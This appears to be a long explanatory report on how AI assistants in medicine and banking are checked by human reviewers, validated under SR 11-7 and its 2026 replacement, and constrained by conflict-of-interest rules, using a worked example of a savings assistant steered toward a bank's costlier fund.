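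Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have been persuaded by it and then read the passages generously. Still, the result is plausible given how the sources differed from those in the trivia study. The trivia sources were generally accurate, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding a contradiction. Chanda's assistant showed the passages it had used to reach its wrong answer, and the physician had to notice that it had misread them or that they were insufficient.

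### A false claim and a slanted selection

A reviewer can tell whether a claim is false if the right document is available. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from a simulated patient record. In the AI summary, the dose of a diabetes drug was increased because the disease was getting worse. A clinician checked the full record and found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

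To spot a slanted selection, a reviewer has to know what is missing, and the difficulty depends on where the missing material is. In the blood thinner case, the cited guideline recommends the cheaper drug equally, so a doctor who reads beyond the cited passage will find it. The document for the bank's expensive fund does not mention the cheap one, but an adviser who knows the bank's products would think of it. The painkiller case is the hardest because only knowledge from outside the corpus could help. All six cited trials did find a ten-point benefit, so a doctor who checked every one would become more confident in an estimate that is too high.

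The available evidence mostly concerns accidental omissions in medical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, says omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Physicians do notice some of them. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians wrote 147 comments on AI summaries of patient charts and reported missing information more often than invented information. However, the comments don't show how many omissions the physicians overlooked. Charts are also unusually easy to check against because they contain everything the summary should have drawn on.

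Accidental omissions can also follow a pattern that reviewers can learn. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI note-takers most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms patients reported, and it suggests that clinicians check for these first. A sponsor's deliberate omissions would instead follow the sponsor's interests, which the doctor may know nothing about.

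An experiment gives reason to doubt that disclosure would solve that. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, and others had advice from a conventional scoring model. One version of the model ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned users of the second that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

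Participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the other version. Those who decided alone had favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory model favoured men. The warning may still have had some effect, since no group used that model without it. Participants also often overrode both versions, even though their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed and most would have earned more by following the advice. In later interviews and workshops with 13 participants, they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An adviser who notices that the bank's assistant favours expensive funds might also put the bank's interests first, and a second reader from the same bank would then add little protection.

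None of these experiments tested teachers, who may face a different obstacle. A teacher who checked the solution to the homework equation would find nothing wrong with it, and would have to read the conversation to see that the assistant had given it to the pupil.

### Where review has worked

Human review can be justified even if reviewers miss most errors. A doctor may know that the 78-year-old has started falling at night, which is not in any guideline and may not be in the record. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, considers human judgement indispensable in consumer lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. Somebody also has to answer for the decision afterwards, which only works if the reviewer can overrule the system. TechDispatch (2025), a data-protection paper on human oversight, lists the reviewer's authority to decide among the things that institutions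 merely assume.

Review can also remove many errors. *For the record* cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an image-reading tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but pathologists adopted its errors in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm only 12 times. Reviewers in both settings had evidence that did not come from the AI, because they could compare the note with what the doctor said or look at the tissue. A doctor who sees only the passages the assistant chose is less able to catch its errors.

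Human review also takes time, and a hospital that bought its assistant to save time will be tempted to allow too little for checking. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves.

Adding a doctor does not reliably improve on the model's average score, either. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were no more accurate than their assistant. The stronger reason to keep a reviewer is to have one when the assistant is wrong, so Chanda and colleagues want evaluators to report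 those cases separately.

A hospital could measure this by planting known errors in a test version of the assistant and counting how many its staff catch. If staff caught all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The hospital could also test for slant by removing every document that favours the cheaper blood thinner and seeing whether anyone notices. If nobody does, telling staff to read the citations more carefully will not help, and the hospital will have to give them a list of recommended drugs compiled from sources outside the corpus.

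## What did SR 11-7 ask of banks, and what governs generative AI now?

Banks have a further check besides the person who reads each answer. Since April 2011, US regulators have wanted people who neither built a model nor use it to examine it, with enough authority to restrict its use. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set this out in guidance that bankers call SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 with technical changes. In April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with guidance that leaves out generative AI. A bank that wants to validate a retrieval-grounded assistant therefore has to adapt methods that regulators wrote for credit scores and trading models.

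### What counted as a model

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) retains the 2011 text. It defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. For example, a formula that uses a borrower's income and debts to estimate their chance of default, say 2%, is a model. The inputs may be qualitative, such as a loan officer's opinion of the borrower, as long as the output is quantitative.

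It was therefore unclear from the start whether SR 11-7's definition of a model covered an assistant that answers in prose. A bank could argue that a language model is a statistical method that calculates the probability of each next word, but its output is a paragraph, which is hardly a quantitative estimate. In a footnote, the regulators asked banks to apply "a rigorous control process" to qualitative approaches outside the definition.

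In the 2011 text, model risk means the potential harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The risk arises when a model's errors make its outputs inaccurate for its design objective and intended uses, or when people use a sound model for something it doesn't suit. Neither cause covers a bad objective. If a bank designed its savings assistant to bring money into its most profitable funds, recommending the fund that charges 1.5% a year over the one that charges 0.2% is neither an error nor a misuse.

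The regulators wanted banks to begin development with a clear statement of purpose and to defend the choices that followed from it. Developers who used stand-in data had to identify, justify and document it. The developers of the health-risk software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have struggled to justify using the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, because they would have had to show that equally sick patients cost about the same to treat.

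### Three parts of validation, on a loan model

The 2011 guidance divides validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. These three parts are easiest to follow on the kind of model the regulators had in mind, such as one that estimates a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design before the bank uses it and again after any material change. They ask why the developers chose the model's variables, whether published research supports the method, whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own, and how the model compares with alternatives. They also run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. If an extra $100 of yearly income moves the estimated chance of default from 2% to 6%, the model is probably unstable.

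Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins using the model. Validators check that the model's input data remain accurate and complete, and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They benchmark the model by comparing its estimates with those from another source, such as a vendor's model or a credit bureau. They also study overrides, cases where a loan officer ignores or reverses the model's output. If officers override the model often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, it probably needs rebuilding.

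Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what then happened. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 defaults. If the borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so in about 95% of years the count should fall between 173 and 227. A count of 260 would lead validators to look for a missing variable or a wrong assumption. It would not prove the model wrong, because defaults cluster in recessions and the true range is wider than this calculation gives. Bankers call this comparison back-testing when it covers a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

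If validators found significant deficiencies in a model, regulators expected the bank to fix them before using it, or to allow its use only under very tight constraints until then. Banks had to review every model at least once a year.

### Effective challenge

In its 2011 letter, the Federal Reserve described effective challenge as a guiding principle throughout the guidance, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are better when they are separate from the developers and their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. To judge influence, the regulators suggested looking for cases where a bank had changed a model, or stopped using it in some way, because of a validator's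 findings. This is a good test because validators can have formal authority that nobody respects.

The regulators also acknowledged that criticism from a model's users has limits. Users tend to question the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay, and they seldom question an output that benefits them. They may even conclude that a model carries little risk because its results look good for the bank. For example, an adviser who earns commission on fund sales has no reason to complain about an assistant that keeps recommending the expensive fund. The regulators therefore advised banks to seek criticism from outside the business line that uses the model. This would help with the adviser's bias, but the independent critic still works for the same bank and judges the model by the bank's objectives.

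### The inventory and bought models

Each bank had to keep an inventory of the models it was using, was developing or had recently retired. Each entry recorded the model's purpose, its expected and actual use, any restrictions, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. A variation of a model that needed its own validation got its own entry. By that rule, an assistant that serves both lending clerks and the public would have two entries, because a mistake that a clerk would notice could mislead a customer.

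These duties also applied to models the bank bought. The bank had to obtain the vendor's test results, evidence of how the vendor had developed the product, and a clear account of where the product might fail. If the vendor would not reveal its code, the bank had to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which need only the inputs and outputs. The bank also had to document how it customised the product, check the product against the bank's own outcomes, and plan for the vendor withdrawing the product or going out of business.

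The last of these matters more for an assistant than for a credit-scoring model. Developers regularly retire language models, so a bank may lose access to a version it has validated.

### Why it became a reference point beyond banking

SR 11-7 suited other sectors partly because its central ideas did not depend on any particular technique. People outside banking can also ask for a statement of purpose, an independent critic, a list of systems in use and a comparison with real outcomes. The guidance was also more than ten years old when governments began writing rules for AI, and by then banks had trained whole departments to test other people's models. Software companies met its requirements when they sold to banks, and could offer the same evidence to their other customers. NIST recommends effective challenge in the playbook for its voluntary AI risk framework, with much the same emphasis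 on experts who have the standing to force changes.

### What changed in April 2026

The new guidance, SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge, the inventory, the three parts of validation and the principle that banks should validate what they buy. It is narrower and less demanding in other respects.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | Only a complex one; simple arithmetic and fixed rules without statistical, economic or financial theory do not count |
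| Model risk | Potential for adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Potential for adverse financial consequences |
| Size of bank | In the FDIC's version, generally $1 billion or more in assets | Most relevant above $30 billion |
| Review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Validators | Generally people with no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
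| Standing | Regulators called its contents supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

The amount of validation a model needs now depends largely on its materiality, which combines its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is the importance of the model's task, so a model that helps to meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need only to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for signs that it is becoming more important. An assistant has no portfolio of its own, so the bank would have to decide whether to measure its exposure by the number of questions it answers or by the amount of money moved after it answers.

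Banks can still face supervisory action if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. But examiners have less room to object to weak procedures alone. The OCC and FDIC adopted standards in August that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. An examiner who found that a bank had never validated its assistant would presumably now have to connect that failure to a loss the bank might suffer.

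The Federal Reserve and the other agencies emphasize the financial consequences of model risk, such as financial loss, errors in financial statements, and flawed financial and risk management decisions. Recommending the expensive fund to the saver with $10,000 would fit these examples only if it eventually cost the bank money, perhaps through a fine or a lawsuit. In the first year, the expensive fund costs the saver about $150 and the cheap one about $20, and the $130 difference is income for the bank.

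The guidance mentions conflicts of interest, but its example is a clash between internal reporting lines, such as those of the team that builds a model and the team that validates it. Conduct rules cover conflicts between the bank and its customers. The agencies also dropped the 2011 passages on stand-in data, overrides, and users who don't challenge results that favour them. They now say only that managers may raise questions, particularly when outcomes are unexpected. An assistant that steadily sends customers to the bank's most profitable fund might produce no unexpected outcomes.

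### The footnote on generative AI

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 in its third footnote, where they call these models "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The bank is therefore still responsible for its assistant, but the agencies have not told it what validation should involve.

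Under the footnote, the guidance's principles still apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. So the reranker, which gives each passage a numerical relevance score, could arguably fall within the guidance, while the language model that writes the answer falls outside it. A bank that validated only the reranker would miss most of what can go wrong.

When the OCC issued the guidance, it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. In mid-May the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned and added that it might inform future supervisory expectations. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December.

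### What examiners use in the meantime

Examiners began asking about AI before the request. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by June they had begun to do so in routine bank examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six unnamed sources in reporting that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks.

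The OCC published its framework for examiners on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. Following Executive Order 14434, it uses the term "super intelligence" for what the agency previously called artificial intelligence. The term includes the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", but it also covers software such as a lending assistant and does not imply that the software is more capable than people. The OCC prepared the document with AI assistance, and a person reviewed and approved it.

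The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. The right-hand column below applies each pillar to the bank's savings assistant.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | For the savings assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | May it recommend a fund, or only describe funds? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is not fit for purpose | How much could a customer lose, and can the bank reverse it? |
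| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Does an adviser approve each recommendation? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Which executive answers for its advice? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Can staff switch it off and still serve customers? |
| Assurance | The evidence that the controls keep working | When did someone independent last test it? |

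Risk classification may depend on the consequences of a failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed to the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach improves on the 2026 model guidance, which excludes fixed-rule software however much damage it could do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists other factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, and the effect on customers.

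The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene. An adviser who approves every fund recommendation is in the loop, but that control depends on the adviser's willingness to object. The framework also encourages examiners to look beyond average performance to rare events that could cause serious harm. It treats the principles of model risk management as useful for generative AI if the bank adapts them to systems that give different answers to the same question and that vendors update continuously.

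The effect on customers gives an examiner a reason to ask about the expensive fund. The purpose pillar helps less than its name suggests, because it covers which actions the system may take, and recommending a fund may be permitted whichever fund the assistant picks.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, Morrison Foerster points out that the framework shows what examiners may consider, and a bank with an upcoming examination would be unwise to ignore it.

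The OCC supervises only federally chartered banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, and in September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own guide for examiners. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the guide contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. Many state-chartered banks are far below the $30 billion mark, so the guide could reach banks that the 2026 model guidance mostly leaves out.

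Opinions differ on whether examiners need more than this. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that they already have tools that can keep these systems safe. He wrote after the federal agencies had stopped short of issuing rules. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, which spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. Harker is right that the old tools fit much of the problem, as the practice of validating an assistant shows, but they are little use if examiners cannot require banks to use them.

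### The UK and Canada

Regulators in Britain and Canada define "model" in ways that fit a language model more easily. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority brought its supervisory statement SS1/23 into effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The statement's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs as well as quantitative ones, and the statement makes a named senior manager responsible for the bank's framework. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly counts AI and machine-learning methods as models and applies to insurers as well as banks. An assistant that writes prose is therefore much more likely to need formal validation in Canada than in the United States.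 Both regulators focus mainly on the soundness of the institutions they supervise, so savers' interests are not their first concern either.

### Testing a lending assistant

The most detailed recent account of how a bank can validate such a system is *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026). It comes from Prometeia, an Italian firm that sells consulting and software to financial institutions, and draws on experience validating generative AI for those clients. The paper argues for what banks should do but doesn't measure how many do it, and Prometeia has a commercial interest in thorough validation. The paper's advice is still close to what the 2011 guidance would imply for such a system.

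They divide the work into five areas: data, model design, performance, use and governance, and technical implementation. The areas are independent, so if a bank buys an assistant to answer its clerks' questions about lending rules, an excellent score for performance cannot make up for a failure in governance.

The validators start with which answers the bank would accept. For example, a clerk might ask whether a self-employed applicant with one year of accounts can get a mortgage. If a senior underwriter must approve such loans, "Yes" would be unsafe, and "Yes, with approval" might be incomplete if it didn't say which underwriter. For some questions, the right response is to send the clerk to a specialist. Payzun and colleagues want the bank to define these categories before it chooses any metric, because otherwise it will tend to measure whatever is easy to count.

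Payzun and colleagues treat the document corpus as effectively part of the model's knowledge. They want validators to check it for duplicates, unsafe content, private information and gaps in language coverage, and to assess how well it represents the intended use. In the lending assistant's corpus, validators might find two versions of the mortgage policy, with the older one not marked as withdrawn. They could also check that every product on the bank's full list has a current document.

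The validators then examine the design. The bank may not need the most advanced model, since a smaller one might suit a task such as sorting questions by topic. The validators also check that the bank has documented its assumptions about users, escalation and its dependence on outside suppliers.

### Finding the part that fails

To show the bank which part to repair, Payzun and colleagues recommend testing retrieval and generation separately. Suppose the lending assistant answers 258 of 300 test questions correctly, or 86%. The validators look at what the search returned and find this:

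| Did the search find the governing rule? | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 264 | 250 | 14 | 0 |
| No | 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

They then give the model the right rule by hand for the 36 questions where the search failed, and it answers 34 of them correctly. With a perfect search, the assistant would have scored (250 + 34)/300, or about 95%. Most of the possible improvement is in the search, so paying for a better language model would probably waste money. The bank should also be wary of the eight correct answers the model gave without the rule, since they may have come from its memory.

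Payzun and colleagues call an evaluation black-box if it uses only the question and the final answer, and grey-box if it adds partial evidence such as the retrieved passages. The test above is grey-box, with a controlled substitution at the end. An agentic assistant also needs white-box testing, in which validators read the full record of its steps. If the assistant can open a customer's file, it might look at the wrong customer's accounts and still answer correctly about the mortgage rule. The validators would check which tools it chose, what it entered into them, whether it had permission, and whether it got stuck repeating a step.

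The bank also rephrases questions, replaces names, adds noise and tries adversarial inputs to see whether the answers hold up. This adapts the 2011 sensitivity analysis and needs no access to the vendor's code. A bank could use the same procedure for the paired test of the savings assistant, changing only which fund earns the bank more. Payzun and colleagues list correctness, completeness, refusals, privacy, fairness where relevant and downstream business impact as qualities to evaluate. They don't include whether the assistant serves the customer or the bank, so a validator would have to choose to add the paired test.

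### The evidence file and the decision

The results go into what Payzun and colleagues call an evidence package, along with the validators' qualitative findings, known failures, repairs, and the controls that will apply during use. The package should report results by category and describe the worst failures, because an average can hide a rare but serious one. If the lending assistant answered 240 of 250 questions about personal loans correctly but only 30 of 50 about small-business loans, its overall score would be 90%, even though a clerk asking about small-business loans would get a wrong or missing answer two times in five.

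The bank uses the package to decide whether to approve the assistant, approve it with conditions or reject it. Here it might approve the assistant for questions about personal loans, block business questions until it has fixed the documents, and require a new test in three months. It would record in its inventory which versions of the language model, search, instructions and corpus the validators tested. Without that record, nobody could tell whether the approval still applied to the system in use.

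These decisions depend more on effective challenge than on any metric. If the manager who bought the assistant also decides whether 90% is good enough, even excellent evidence may make no difference. Under the 2011 guidance, staff outside the business line were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use. A bank can give its validators the same authority over an assistant, even though no current guidance covers assistants.

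### When the vendor changes the model

A newer language model may score higher on benchmarks but refuse different questions, cite sources differently, or use tools less reliably. Payzun and colleagues therefore treat a new language model, embedding model, retriever, prompt template or guardrail as a controlled change that requires retesting. The bank should rerun previously accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios.

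Here too, the totals can hide new errors. Suppose the old model answered 282 of the 300 questions correctly and the new one answers 285. The new model may have corrected 14 wrong answers but missed 11 questions that the old one got right. If four of those 11 concern loans that need an underwriter's approval, the bank has good reason to postpone the update despite the better score. The 2011 guidance recommended a similar comparison for a revised model, in which the bank ran both versions and checked them against real outcomes before switching to the new one.

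A bank can do this only if it knows about the change in time. It would need a contract that requires the vendor to give notice and keep the old version available during testing. It also needs a reserve of questions that the vendor has never seen. A bank without such a contract could ask the same questions every night and investigate when the answers shift, but its clerks would notice the change first.

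### Outcomes analysis when the output is prose

Outcomes analysis is the hardest of the three parts to apply to an assistant. A loan model predicts an event, and a year later the bank can count how often it happened. An assistant's answer, such as "A senior underwriter must approve this loan", doesn't predict anything. The bank can check the answer against its policy, but that doesn't show what the clerk who asked did with it.

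The bank can instead check the decisions that clerks made using the answers. Suppose it audits 500 loans made with the assistant and 500 made without it, and finds that 10 of the first group and 25 of the second breached lending policy. The breach rate is three percentage points lower with the assistant, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The comparison would be worthless if clerks had used the assistant only for easy loans, so the bank should decide at random which branches get it first. It could compare complaints, corrections and referrals to specialists in the same way. The 2011 guidance also allowed expert judgement to supplement the numbers, so an underwriter could also read a sample of the loan files.

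The outcome that matters most to the savings assistant's customers won't be known for twenty years. For models with long horizons, the 2011 guidance suggests tracking early-warning measures from shortly after launch while the real results accumulate. One measure could be the average yearly charge on the funds the assistant recommends. If it recommends the 1.5% fund to 60% of savers and the 0.2% fund to the other 40%, the average is 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 0.2% = 0.98%, even though every saver could have held the same shares for 0.2%. The bank could calculate this in the first week without marking any answers for accuracy.

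Whether the bank would do so depends on its written objective. Under the 2026 guidance, outcomes analysis assesses performance "relative to model objectives and business use". A bank that voluntarily applied that standard to its assistant could count money flowing into the 1.5% fund as a success.

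## Which financial rules govern whose interests an assistant serves?

Conduct rules govern how financial firms treat their customers, so they can forbid a result that a bank's own validators would count as a success. Most of these rules predate AI assistants, and each covers only certain firms, products or kinds of answer. They are easier to compare when applied to a hypothetical assistant that favours its owner's funds.

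### An assistant that finds the bank's own funds first

The saver with $10,000 to invest for twenty years now asks the assistant in a bank's investment app. The app sells the bank's own fund, which charges 1.5%. The 0.2% fund, which holds the same shares, comes from an outside manager. The corpus contains accurate documents on both. The reranker scores the best passage on the outside fund at 0.82 and the best passage on the bank's fund at 0.78. However, a product manager has set the search to add 0.10 to every passage about an in-house fund. Five in-house passages now outrank the outside fund's, and only the top five go into the prompt. The model describes the bank's fund accurately and cites its documents, but it never receives the page on the cheaper fund.

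The paired test that tells the model which fund earns the bank more would miss this, because the search adds the bonus before the model receives anything. Testers would have to run the same questions with the bonus on and off. Suppose that over 300 questions the assistant recommends the bank's fund 231 times with the bonus and 96 times without it, and the outside fund otherwise. The average charge on the recommended funds is 1.20% with the bonus and 0.62% without. If 10,000 savers each invested $10,000 as the assistant suggested, the bonus would cost them about $585,000 in the first year.

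A bank could get a similar result by accident. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers and investment advisers, gives an example in *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). If a firm's software has current, lower costs for the firm's own products but outdated, higher costs for identical products from rivals, it will favour the firm's products even if nobody intended it to. The same could happen with an assistant if the bank re-indexed its own documents every night but outside managers' documents only once a quarter.

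### Brokers and advisers

US banks usually sell funds through an affiliated brokerage or advisory firm. If a brokerage runs the app, it has to follow Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019. A broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. It has to consider the costs and the reasonably available alternatives. It doesn't have to recommend the cheapest product every time, but it would struggle to justify charging 1.5% for the same shares it also sells for 0.2%.

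The regulation applies only to recommendations. Whether an answer counts as one depends partly on how closely the firm tailors it to the customer and whether the customer could reasonably take it as a call to act. "This fund suits a twenty-year goal like yours" probably counts, but a list of facts about several funds might not, even if it always puts the bank's own funds first.

Regulation Best Interest is also strictest about the incentives of individual staff, such as sales contests, which firms must mitigate or in some cases eliminate. Firms can often deal with their own conflicts of interest by disclosing them. An assistant earns no commission, so a bank that replaces its salespeople with an assistant removes the incentives the regulation treats most strictly, but still has its own conflicts of interest. The broker's duty of care still applies.

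An investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty throughout the relationship. It must not put its own interests above theirs, and it must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Neither this standard nor the one for brokers requires proof that the firm meant to favour itself.

Two sets of cases that the SEC cites resemble the savings example. Seventy-nine advisers settled charges in 2019 that they had put clients into versions of mutual funds that carried an extra fee when cheaper versions were available. The advisers or their affiliates routinely received the fee. The settlements returned more than $125 million to investors. In 2022, Charles Schwab settled a case about its robo-adviser, which builds portfolios automatically. The SEC alleged that Schwab attributed the portfolios to a "disciplined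 portfolio construction methodology" when it had set their cash holdings at levels that guaranteed revenue to an affiliate. In both, the SEC's complaint was mainly about disclosure. An adviser that told clients about the 0.10 bonus would therefore be in a stronger position, although few savers would know how to use the information.

### Lending

Fair-lending law covers credit, so it does not apply to the saver's question about funds, but it would apply if the bank's assistant suggested loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex, age, national origin and income from public assistance, and the Fair Housing Act adds protections for home loans. Lenders may not steer borrowers towards more expensive loans on these grounds. The assistant would not break these laws if it promoted the bank's most profitable loan equally to everyone.

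Retrieval can also produce unequal treatment that nobody planned. Suppose the bank has translated only the document on its most expensive loan into Spanish. Customers who ask in Spanish might then hear about only that loan, while those who ask in English hear about three. Lawyers would call this disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice harms a protected group without good reason. Federal regulators have been moving away from enforcing the disparate-impact test. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact in July 2025, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the test from its lending regulation. An assistant that treats customers differently because of a protected characteristic is easier to challenge than one that does so because of a gap in its corpus.

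### The UK's test of outcomes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, brought its Consumer Duty into force in July 2023. The duty's main principle is that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA looks for good outcomes in four areas: product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support.

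The most useful difference from the American rules is that the duty can apply even when an assistant's answer doesn't count as advice. A UK bank could not avoid it by having the assistant only describe funds. The bank must also monitor the outcomes its customers get, and its board must review them at least once a year. That review should include figures such as the average charge on the funds customers buy after using the assistant.

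The duty does not oblige a firm to sell the cheapest product, and "fair value" is open to interpretation. A bank could say that its 1.5% pays for better service, but this would be hard to defend if customers got the same app and the same shares with either fund. Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the duty itself, so enforcement depends largely on the FCA and on complaints to the ombudsman.

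### The SEC's plan to regulate the technology

In July 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to propose a rule aimed at conflicts of interest built into software, as Powell (2023) reported in *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*. The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes" when a firm used it to interact with investors. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* lists generative language models among the technologies the proposal covered.

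A firm would have had to work through three steps:

1. Examine each use of the technology, including reasonably foreseeable future uses, for conflicts of interest.
2. Decide whether any of those conflicts put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.
3. Eliminate each conflict that did, or neutralise its effect.

The firm would also have had to document the technology's material features, its conflicts of interest, and how the firm had assessed and dealt with those conflicts. In the savings example, the bank would have had to find the 0.10 bonus, work out how it affected recommendations, and remove it or cancel its effect. Disclosing the bonus in the terms and conditions would not have been enough.

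The SEC had two reasons for going beyond disclosure. Accurate disclosures about a system that learns investors' preferences and handles huge numbers of interactions could be long, technical and constantly changing, so investors might not understand them. Firms could also measure the problem, because many of these technologies allow A/B testing, such as comparing recommendations with the in-house bonus on and off.

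Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued in the agency's 2023 announcement that firms should not put their interests ahead of investors' "regardless of the technology used". Supporters could also point out that an existing rule, Regulation Best Interest, does not cover apps on which customers choose their own investments without a recommendation, although such apps can still influence them. When the SEC asked for views on these apps in 2021, it received more than 2,300 comments. An investor-rights clinic at Pace University wrote that novice investors often took lists of rising shares, push notifications and similar features as advice.

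Critics thought the proposal was far too broad. Mondaq's *Broker-Dealers and Advisers Beware* accepts that the proposal's requirements may not look excessive in isolation, but warns that its definitions could capture almost every communication with a retail customer. The SEC's description of the technologies included lookup tables, so a firm might have had to examine a simple retirement calculator as well as a language model. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, objected to the "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. These costs would have hurt small firms most, and some might have stopped offering useful tools.

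Others thought existing duties were enough. The trading app Robinhood had told the SEC in 2021 that conflicts were nothing new in finance and that investors could navigate them if firms disclosed them adequately. This argument is fair for a commission that a customer can see, but weaker for a search setting that affects which products the customer hears about, particularly in an app outside Regulation Best Interest. The critics' objection to the rule's breadth is stronger, though a rule covering only software that ranks or recommends products could have addressed much of it.

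The SEC considered a narrower version of the rule that would have exempted technology using large datasets if the firm had no reason to believe the data favoured it. But this might have rewarded firms for not checking their data. For example, a bank whose documents on outside funds were out of date could have qualified because nobody had compared the dates.

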